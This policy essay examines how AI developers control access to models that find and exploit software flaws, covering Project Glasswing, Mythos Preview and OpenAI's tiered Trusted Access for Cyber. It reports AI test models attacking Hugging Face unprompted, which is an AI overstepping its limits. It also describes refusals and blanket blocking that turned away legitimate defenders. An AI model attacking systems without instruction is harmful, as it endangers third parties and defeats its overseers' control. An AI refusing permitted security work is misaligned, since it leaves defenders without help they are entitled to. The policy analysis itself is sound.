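In other fields, disclosure can do much less to help defenders. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key and a lock. He knew of no simple, completely effective fix other than abandoning master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves against nuclear weapons.

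Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed the norms of software disclosure without checking whether the same conditions held. Much AI misuse exploits social habits, which can't be patched. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop treating a familiar voice as evidence of who is calling. Detection helps only partly, because attackers can train their systems to evade it and screening every call would be expensive and intrusive. Some defenders are large technology companies, which would probably make the relevant discovery even if nobody published it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

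Their argument about social habits doesn't apply to an AI method for finding software flaws, since programmers can patch what it finds. In this respect, the method is closer to ordinary security research than to voice imitation. But they argued for disclosing software flaws on the assumption that patches arrive within weeks, and the maintainers facing a backlog of Anthropic's reports aren't patching that quickly. Disclosure norms may therefore work badly for such methods because a good one can find more flaws than people have time to fix, a problem the paper didn't emphasise.

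The paper grew out of an argument about GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It released larger versions in stages. Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy to show that the delay was futile. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't settle much, because the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing.

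### Altman and Smith in 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now supports government authority over sensitive cryptographic research. In a podcast posted on 6 December 2026, he called cryptography a "huge national security issue" and said he expected the government to set the rules. Kitson quotes him as saying that the government was right to claim decisions such as the order of events, how people verify the algorithms and "who sees what, when".

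Altman's position is mostly about the order of events. In the same interview, he said he expected many models around the world to become very good at mathematics and to find serious flaws in current cryptography. If he is right, current cryptography will not stay secure for long whatever the government does, and secrecy can only allow more time to replace it. He also runs one of the few companies that would be included in such an arrangement, so he has less to lose from it than an independent researcher does.

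Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, would go further and put two uses of AI off limits to private companies: applications designed to break encryption, and AI that builds ever more capable AI with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*). In *AI safety can't wait*, Smith (2026) wrote that technology was moving faster than people's ability to keep the public safe. He told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong in a government-backed national laboratory rather than at a company like his own.

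CNA's *Microsoft sounds alarm on AI risks, urges self-improvement limits* (2026) quotes Microsoft's president as saying, "Without reliable encryption, every aspect of our societies would be put at risk." ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026) also reports his view that companies can't regulate themselves effectively while they compete for customers. That's a fair argument for having someone other than the companies decide, but it doesn't by itself show that a government laboratory would make better decisions.

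Some evidence suggests that the government has the expertise. After intruders got into Gmail accounts and stole intellectual property, Google asked the NSA for help. Landau (2015) defended that decision in *Under the Radar* on the grounds that no other government agency had the necessary skills. But helping one company after a break-in is a much smaller job than controlling a whole field of research.

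Smith's ban would also be hard to define. Altman expects models to gain the ability to break encryption from general skill at mathematics, so a ban on applications designed for codebreaking would miss them. A ban broad enough to include them could cover any model good enough to help a number theorist. Microsoft also wants to exempt open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, from government testing before release. The exemption would spare small developers, but it could allow a model that is good at cryptanalysis to be released without government testing.

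The NSA's own proposals are less settled. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the agency was considering security clearances and a first look at significant findings.

### Where the premises hold

The official's reasons apply very unevenly to the different kinds of information she might want to protect:

| Reason for secrecy | Software flaw | Weakness in an encryption algorithm | AI method for finding flaws |
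|---|---|---|---|
| Repair takes years | Mainly in devices that nobody updates | Usually | A patch fixes each flaw, never the method |
| It exposes many systems at once | If the code is common | If the algorithm is common | Yes |
| Rival states would steal it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversaries can read old recordings | Rarely | Yes for encryption, no for signatures | Only if it works on encryption |
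| News of it causes costly alarm | Seldom | Often | Unclear |
| Agencies lose sources | Usually one of many | Possibly a major one | Many, if defenders use it widely |

Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when they learn of a weakness, so keeping an encryption weakness secret is useful for as long as the recordings matter. This is the best reason for treating encryption separately, but it doesn't apply to digital signatures. Someone who learns to forge signatures in 2030 threatens only the systems that still accept them then. Secrecy about a signature weakness is therefore useful until people finish switching away from the old signatures.

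The risk of theft is a reason for secrecy, but it also makes secrecy less reliable. If a foreign intelligence service can copy an attack method from a company's computers, withholding the method from the public keeps American hospitals from learning about it without hindering the foreign service. The risk of theft therefore supports stronger security and giving fewer people access, but it supports a long embargo only if those measures prevent theft.

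If a method needs an unreleased model, keeping it secret becomes less useful as rivals catch up. An official who accepts Altman's forecast should therefore want a review date on any restriction. A rule that made sense when three companies could find such weaknesses may only hold back defenders once thirty companies can.

The premise about public alarm looks the weakest, judging by what the NSA did. According to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), the agency announced on 2 December that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptography in current use. It accepted some public alarm and the risk of pointing rivals towards the weakness so that people would upgrade their encryption sooner. In Mosca's terms, it gave up a little of z to shorten y.

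## The case for giving defenders access first, and Project Glasswing

Publishing a weakness informs both attackers and defenders, while hiding it leaves most defenders as exposed as before. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can instead decide what the model will do for each user. It can let a browser maker search its own code for flaws and refuse the same request from a stranger. Advocates call this strategy differential access, which means shaping who can use a capable AI system so that defenders gain more than attackers.

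Differential access is meant to avoid the hardest case in Swire's model, where information would greatly help both attackers and defenders. Swire expected secrets shared with trusted technicians to leak, but access to a model is easier to control than knowledge of a flaw because a company can cut off a user who misbehaves. The company can't control what the model has already produced, however, and a list of flaws or a working exploit can leak from a trusted user like any other file.

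### Three approaches to access

Advocates of differential access describe three approaches, which become stricter as a model becomes more dangerous:

| Approach | Who gets the capability | When it is suitable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Anyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | The model adds little to what attackers already have | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | Verified users, with more for the most trusted | The model would help attackers noticeably | Vetting is slow and complicated |
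| Deny by default | A few closely monitored defenders | The model could give small groups the abilities of a state's hackers | Most defenders go without |

Some defenders should benefit even under the strictest approach, in which a developer doesn't let outsiders use its model at all. The developer could run the model itself to attack a cloud provider's network, with the provider's permission, and give the provider a list of weaknesses to fix.

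Advocates worry that if a developer denies the capability to everyone, defenders who have never had such a model could face attackers who have one. Advocates call this an "offensive overhang". The most capable attackers may steal the model or build their own, and others can use open-weight models that are only a little behind the leading ones. Advocates also complain that AI companies usually decide whether to release a capability by asking how much harm it could do, without asking which defenders need it.

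The warning is more persuasive about foreign intelligence services than about ordinary criminals. A gang that can't steal a model may have to wait for access as long as a hospital does. Neither has an advantage over the other during that time, but the hospital loses time it could have spent making repairs. The case for early access therefore depends on how much defenders repair before attackers catch up.

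### How a developer would choose

The developer first measures what its model can do. Advocates suggest using a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, which runs from 0, for no hacking skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model gets a separate score for each kind of task, and the developer treats it according to its highest score, so a model that scores 2 at avoiding detection and 5 at finding flaws counts as a 5. The scores measure ability as a rough substitute for risk, which is harder to estimate because it also depends on how quickly attackers and defenders adopt the model.

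Next, the developer decides what it wants defenders to achieve. A goal like "fewer flaws in open-source software" is too vague to help it choose users. If the goal is to catch flaws before release, the people who write the code should have the model, but security researchers may be a better choice for removing flaws from old code.

The developer then assesses possible users by their criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much a successful attack on the organisation would harm others. Maturity is whether the organisation can use the model well and keep intruders away from it. The makers of operating systems score highly on both, so they are among the first to get access. Independent security researchers can start work quickly but are less critical, so they would come later.

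A water company is a harder case. Many people depend on it, but it may have only a few security staff, who might not have time to use the model. An intruder who stole one employee's login could also use the model to plan attacks. Advocates still treat such organisations as a top priority, but would often help them through the firms that supply their security products. The water company would get better protection without running the model itself.

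### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the most prominent test of these ideas, on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model publicly. In the terms above, this was close to denying access by default.

Anthropic's main worry was Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn a flaw into a building block for an attack and then combine several blocks into a complete attack. In an earlier test on the Firefox browser, the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's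 cybersecurity capabilities*. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that confines a hijacked web page, so these were not complete attacks on an ordinary user's computer.

Finding flaws with the model also took little skill or money. Anthropic engineers without security training asked it to find a way to run commands on another machine, and had a working exploit the next morning. The researchers ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine over the network, and several dozen other problems.

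Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compared the models to fuzzers, programs that feed random data to other software until it crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers have since become a standard tool for defenders. The researchers thought attackers might still gain more from AI at first if companies released models carelessly, so they wanted defenders to start early. The comparison may be a little too reassuring, because an attacker still has to work out how to use a crash that a fuzzer finds, and Mythos Preview can often do that part as well.

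### Members, permitted uses and payment

Anthropic named twelve launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose these organisations for their reach, since fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs the update. The launch announcement gave other organisations no way to apply, apart from a separate scheme for open-source maintainers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described two months of behind-the-scenes lobbying for access.

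Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, protect computers and phones, and carry out penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). The model also helped staff at one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

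Anthropic used classifiers, automated filters that flag possible misuse, to monitor partners but not to block them. It did this because a partner often needs an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and a filter can't easily distinguish that request from an attacker's. Monitoring without blocking makes the model more useful, but it relies on choosing trustworthy partners and noticing misuse afterwards. Each additional partner also created another place where access could be stolen.

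Anthropic paid for most of the early use. It committed up to $100 million in credits, or about $2 million for each organisation if divided equally among the first fifty or so. That $2 million would pay for at least a hundred searches as expensive as the OpenBSD one. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

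The company also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Unlike credits, which pay for a model's work, cash can pay for a maintainer's time. Partners could use credits to write patches as well as to find flaws, but somebody still had to check and release each patch. By May, Anthropic said that the slow part was verifying, reporting and fixing flaws.

Partners had few public obligations. Anthropic said partners would share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able", and promised to report publicly within 90 days. It published an update after about six weeks. The published launch terms didn't require partners to say how many flaws they had found or to fix them by a certain date. Anthropic wrote its disclosure deadlines for flaws that it discovers itself, so a partner that found a flaw in its own product could decide when to fix it and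 whether to tell anyone.

This freedom probably made it easier to recruit companies quickly, since few would invite a competitor or an AI company to publicise their mistakes. It also meant outsiders would have to judge the programme mainly by what Anthropic and its partners chose to publish.

### Totals before details

Anthropic needed to show that the programme was working while nearly all the flaws were still unfixed. Its rule was to publish totals and a few examples first, and the details of each flaw only once users had the patch. It pointed out that under the usual 90-day deadline, published flaws always show what models could do some months earlier. Someone who decided in April to wait for the details would not have learned what Mythos Preview could do until the summer.

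A published total of vulnerabilities, like the NCSC's warning about AI-assisted attacks, reveals very little to attackers but gives a hospital a reason to prepare for many more software updates. However, nobody outside the company that publishes the total can check it, and that company also sells the model.

On launch day, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some undisclosed flaws to make its claims easier to check later. A hash is a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and Anthropic also uses hashes in its public ledger. Carlini and colleagues listed 15 hashes, for findings that included two attacks on web browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen, and three flaws in cryptography libraries.

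Anthropic computes the hashes with SHA-3, a public method, so readers can check them as they can the ledger's. When Anthropic publishes a report after a fix, a match with the hash from April shows that the report already existed then in exactly the same form. Changing even a comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second report with the same hash.

An attacker could try to guess a report's text, compute the hash of the guess and check it against the ledger. This might work if the report contained only "missing length check" and the name of a library. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the ledger's reports also contain technical details, steps for reproducing the flaw and a hash of the file that triggers it, so an attacker who could guess all of that would already know the flaw.

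A fingerprint proves only that Anthropic has a particular file. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the files could even be empty. Readers can't tell whether a flaw is real or serious until Anthropic publishes the report, which it promised to do no later than 135 days after telling the software's maker about the flaw.

In the later ledger, Anthropic takes the date beside each hash from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared online. Independent proof has to come from a saved copy of the page. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic published the ledger on 22 May and did not update it until about the start of September. A hash that first appeared in that update proves only that Anthropic had the report by September, even if the date beside it is in June.

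The ledger makes it difficult to hide failures. Anthropic says it never removes a hash, and it marks an entry as withdrawn if the finding turns out to be wrong or someone already knew about it. But the ledger covers only the open-source software that Anthropic searched. It has no hashes for the flaws that partners found in their own products, which are the source of the programme's best-known figure.

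### What the partners found

In about a month, some 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Anthropic reported that most partners had each found hundreds, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

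The total of 10,000 flaws is Anthropic's own figure, and it is not entirely clear whose findings it includes. At the start of its May update, Anthropic attributed the flaws to itself and its partners together, but later in the update it attributed them to the partners alone. The difference could be large, because Anthropic's separate search of open-source projects had found 6,202 flaws that the model itself rated high or critical. Anthropic again attributed the total to the partners alone in June, so that is probably the correct reading.

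Anthropic also didn't say who had rated the severity of the partners' flaws. The model's ratings tend to be too high, judging by the open-source search, where human reviewers confirmed only 62% of the flaws they checked as high or critical. If the partners relied on the model's ratings and it was wrong equally often, only about 6,200 of their 10,000 flaws would be serious, which would still be a remarkable result for a month's work. But the partners may have checked every rating themselves, in which case no correction is necessary.

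Mozilla's figures are easier to check because Mozilla published them itself. They may not belong in the partners' total, since Anthropic listed them with the results of outside testers. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's account. Mozilla had fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 while working with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found.

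The increase is more than twelvefold, but the better model may not explain all of it. Mozilla's engineers had been practising with AI since February, and they gave the model custom software to run tests and confirm its findings. Some of the 271 flaws affected only one layer of the browser's defences, so an attacker would have needed other flaws to take over a computer. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no bug that "an elite human researcher" could not have found. The model's advantage was that it could find many such bugs quickly.

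Project Glasswing's results do not show what the same teams would have found with a model that anyone could buy. A test could give two similar groups of engineers the same code, tools, money and time, with one group using Mythos Preview and the other a publicly available model. Without such a test, it is hard to separate the effect of the restricted model from the effect of fifty large organisations suddenly searching their own code with AI.

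Some evidence suggests that the second effect was important. Carlini and colleagues had found high- and critical-severity flaws almost everywhere they looked with Claude Opus 4.6, and thought that many companies could find hundreds in their own software with models already on sale. Anthropic then released Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's code and suggests fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Most of these may have been easier or less serious than the flaws Mythos Preview found, but customers fixed them without special access.

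The partners' figures also count discoveries, which don't protect users until the flaws are fixed. Mozilla is an exception, since it counted flaws it had fixed. For the others, there are only indirect signs of progress. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, Microsoft expected its number of patches to keep growing, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. None of this shows what fraction of the 10,000 flaws remained unfixed.

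### Criticism in November

Much of the later criticism confused the partners' work with Anthropic's own search of open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a post by a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counted only 217 fixes in the ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported the same number. Anthropic's own count of known patches was almost three times as high, but neither number includes what Apple or Cloudflare fixed in its own products. The criticism is fair when applied to the open-source search, but it is little evidence of whether early access helped the partners.

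VulnCheck also cited more than 1,600 ledger entries marked "duplicate" as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first. This appears to be a misreading. Anthropic marks a finding "duplicate" when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, and "withdrawn" when somebody else already knew about the flaw. The duplicates instead suggest that Anthropic's early totals were too high.

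According to the same post, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and knew of attacks using only two of them. It concluded that the flaws were much less dangerous than Anthropic had implied. But a programme that fixed flaws before attackers found them would also result in few attacks. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare the flaws with others of similar severity that became public at about the same time. The 442 entries also leave out flaws still under embargo and any that partners fixed without announcing them.

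### From fifty organisations to general release

Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June, announcing about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The company chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not publish the calculations behind that estimate.

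This brought in more critical organisations that were short of security staff, as well as suppliers whose code many others use. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such models. It couldn't vet that many individually with the same care, so it would have to find a safer way to release the model widely.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a way to make the company's new model broadly available while blocking dual-use security work. This helps reconcile the two decisions, because refusing both good and bad requests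 avoided the difficult task of telling them apart. Axios reported that Anthropic expected to turn away some legitimate security work as a result.

The less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, went to approved defenders. Later in June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models, which shows that defenders who depend on early access can lose it suddenly. Access had resumed by 21 August, when Anthropic announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 search their code through Claude Security and that security companies could build the model into their own products. In both cases the customer would receive a particular result, such as a list of flaws or a proposed patch, and couldn't ask the model for an exploit.

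Claude Security resembles the service that advocates of differential access suggested for the most dangerous models, and it could help a water company that has nobody to run the model. It works best when customers search code that only they have. Someone who searches an open-source library also learns about flaws in everyone else's copy, and a description of a flaw is often enough for another AI model to start building an exploit. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, so protection against misuse depends partly on how well Anthropic enforces that condition.

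In October, Anthropic merged the programme into a larger system of verified access, and the original members moved to its most permissive level. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company reviews applications for that level together with the US government. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* two further additions that month: open-source projects could choose to receive the model's bug reports without waiting for a human check, and eleven firms joined a scheme for protecting industrial control systems.

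### Whether the head start was long enough

The length of the head start depends on when it ended, and people can reasonably choose different dates:

| Date in 2026 | Weeks after launch | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | About 50 organisations, some of which had started weeks earlier |
| 2 June | 8 | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | 9 | The public, with dual-use security work blocked |
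| 21 August | 19 | Business customers, through a tool that searches their code |
| 6 October | 26 | Verified security professionals, at three levels |

Anthropic's lead over other AI companies was very short. On launch day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, and the UK AI Security Institute later rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as highly as Mythos Preview on its hacking tests. This didn't necessarily end the defenders' advantage, because OpenAI also planned to restrict its model to a small group of companies. But Anthropic could not have preserved that advantage alone, since it depended on other companies restricting access too.

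The general release in June is also an imperfect end date for the head start, because only attackers who could get past Fable 5's safeguards would have had a comparable model after nine weeks. The more important date is probably when an equally capable model becomes available without effective safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without protection against misuse. That would give the first partners eight to fourteen months from the launch, though they might have had no head start over a foreign intelligence service with its own model.

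Whether nine weeks or fourteen months is enough depends on the software. Mozilla could search its code, write the fixes and send them to users in a single browser update within weeks of the launch. Cloudflare runs its most important systems itself and can fix them without waiting for customers to install anything. For companies like these, even the shortest estimated period was long enough to be useful.

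Router owners in the invented example needed much more time. The volunteers took 40 days to fix their library, so a nine-week head start would leave only 23 days for the router maker to adopt the fix and the owners to install it. Many owners would still be exposed when it ended. Fourteen months might be enough for routers that update themselves, but it would not help those whose maker has stopped supporting them.

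The organisations that joined in June were in a worse position than the first partners. If the head start ended with Fable 5, they had one week, and they would have spent some of it meeting Anthropic's security requirements. Power and water companies also tend to use equipment that they can't easily shut down for an update. The June group would have gained more from joining in April, but Anthropic would then have had to vet four times as many organisations before the launch, including some with weaker security. Anthropic was probably right to start with companies whose products many others use, because their patches also protect the organisations that were still waiting.

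Withholding the model gave companies that could repair their software quickly time to do so, with little downside. For everyone else, a longer head start would have helped only if more people had been available to check and install the fixes. Anthropic had begun to recognise this by June, when it said it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In August it announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, but the funding again came as credits for its models.

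## Access by verified identity

OpenAI started with a scheme that could admit far more people than Anthropic's Project Glasswing. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing began. The scheme lets people who prove their identity use OpenAI's models for security work with fewer refusals.

### Why OpenAI checks identities

It is hard for filters to distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's, so OpenAI decided to consider who was asking as well. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in fixing the code or in breaking into a system.

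OpenAI began identity verification as a pilot that it expected very few users to need, according to *Cyber Safety*, its guide for developers. The company's new filters had restricted some accounts' use of GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for security work at the time, and the owners could regain access by verifying their identity.

By April OpenAI wanted to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its programme. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and favoured objective criteria and increasingly automatic checks. This sounds like a criticism of Glasswing, though OpenAI didn't name it. Some companies joined both programmes. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed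 JPMorgan Chase, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the participants, and Anthropic had chosen all three as launch partners. OpenAI's approach therefore probably most helped the smaller teams and individuals whom Anthropic had not invited.

### How people and teams join

Individuals apply online. According to Biometric Update, applicants show a government identity document to Persona, a verification company, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. OpenAI then makes its own decision. In a thread on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant complained that they were rejected after passing Persona's check. The company replied that staff could not explain or override the result, and that applicants could not retry or appeal. OpenAI later began offering some applicants another attempt,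 but its support staff still can't change a decision. Automatic checks may prevent favouritism, but a refusal without reasons can seem as arbitrary as favouritism to a researcher who needs the model.

An organisation applies once for its whole team. It describes its security work and how it plans to use the models, and an administrator then chooses which employees get access. OpenAI says that buying its products does not guarantee approval.

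These checks establish who opened an account, but not who uses it later. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on login protection that resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems had this protection.

In August OpenAI announced that every individual member would need a hardware security key, a small device for logging in. Existing members had until 1 October to comply. A digital key stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because OpenAI wants a key that nobody can copy off the device. Members who turn the protection off lose access until they verify their identity again.

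### The same request at different levels

In May OpenAI offered three levels of access: the standard GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for verified users, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated the differences with two requests about a published flaw in widely used web software.

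The user first asked for a working exploit, which a defender might need to check that a fix worked. The standard model refused and offered safer help, such as a program that looks for outdated versions. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit and a small vulnerable program to test it on.

The user then asked to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 refused, even for a verified user, and suggested ways to check the user's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed, and tested its work on a vulnerable program running locally. The published request named a website but didn't mention the owner's permission. If OpenAI left nothing out, it relies only on vetting users, making them accept its terms and monitoring what they do to ensure that such tests are legal.

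OpenAI recommended the middle level for most defensive work, including reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking patches. Its guide to these levels, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, also listed cryptographic research as a permitted use. The filters still blocked stealing passwords, hiding from security software, spreading malicious software and breaking into other people's systems.

An attacker could still gain a lot from the middle level. In the router example, a model that turns a published flaw into a working exploit would help the router maker test its update, but would also help a criminal break into routers that don't have the update yet.

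### Permission and skill

Separate filters can stop a request to an OpenAI model before the model answers, and the model itself is trained to refuse some requests. OpenAI can relax the filters for a verified account, but the trained refusals remain, so it also trains separate Cyber models.

The first of these, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was released in April. It refused fewer requests and was better at analysing compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI trained the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, so it did not expect the preview to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. The full version, released in June, scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of security skills, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

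Defenders were still complaining about frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under its Daybreak brand of security products. Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on general models, while Daybreak Red gave access to the Cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported how often each model went along with advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login:

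| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue members gained almost nothing on these requests, though the test left out the everyday defensive work that Blue is meant for. It also measured whether the models complied, not how capable they were. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a browser flaw into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits. The general model was evidently capable of this work and did it in some settings. The 2% figure is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with Blue access couldn't get help with an exploit.

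### Stricter limits for Astra

A break-in that July had shown how refusals can hurt defenders. AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Verification could prevent such refusals, but only if the victim had applied for it before the attack.

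The incident also made OpenAI more cautious. When it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability in September, it offered the model's strongest security features only to a small group of testers. These included the US government and some companies responsible for important infrastructure, whose names OpenAI declined to give. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get the general model within days. OpenAI had said Blue members would get access for advanced security work after the first testers.

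Most Blue members were still waiting under the terms in force late in the year:

| Model | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards for most members | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
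| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so independent researchers generally get no more help with security work from Astra than other customers do. OpenAI still verifies many people, but it now selects organisations to use its strongest models, much as Anthropic did in April.

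Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could greatly strengthen attacks. Those customers can connect only from internet addresses they have registered, so a stolen login alone isn't enough. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets for a test. Checking identities would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because no outsider had misused the models.

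OpenAI has other ways to help organisations that can't run the models themselves. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a scheme in which approved security firms use the models for clients, who never get direct access. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support for essential services. Either would probably suit a water company better than having its own Blue account.

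### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic opened its own programme for verified users in mid-April 2026, shortly after launching Glasswing. The programme was free and offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. AppSec Santa (2026) published the account of a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and who had approval by the afternoon.

Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered three tiers of access, all of which include its Mythos models. Defense Access is open to individuals and covers work such as responding to break-ins and checking whether reported flaws are real. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and building exploits. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users each, and reviews were taking longer than the two-week target. Specialized Access is for testing critical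 systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, with up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government.

A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and publish information about its services. It must also supply a recent client reference, contract or test report. A foreign intelligence service could set up a firm that meets these requirements, but most criminals would probably find it easier to steal a real tester's login. Anthropic therefore also requires applicants to confirm that they run background checks and use company-controlled devices.

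Every tier prohibits extortion, physical damage and attacks that take systems offline. In a letter to an applicant, hosted by Fintable (2026), Anthropic's safeguards team also prohibited developing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The letter invited verified users to report mistaken blocks. Anthropic's December ban on developing new attacks against widely used encryption also applies to verified users.

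Members can also use the programme through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can't use it there yet, because Bedrock doesn't support the human review of suspicious activity that Anthropic normally requires.

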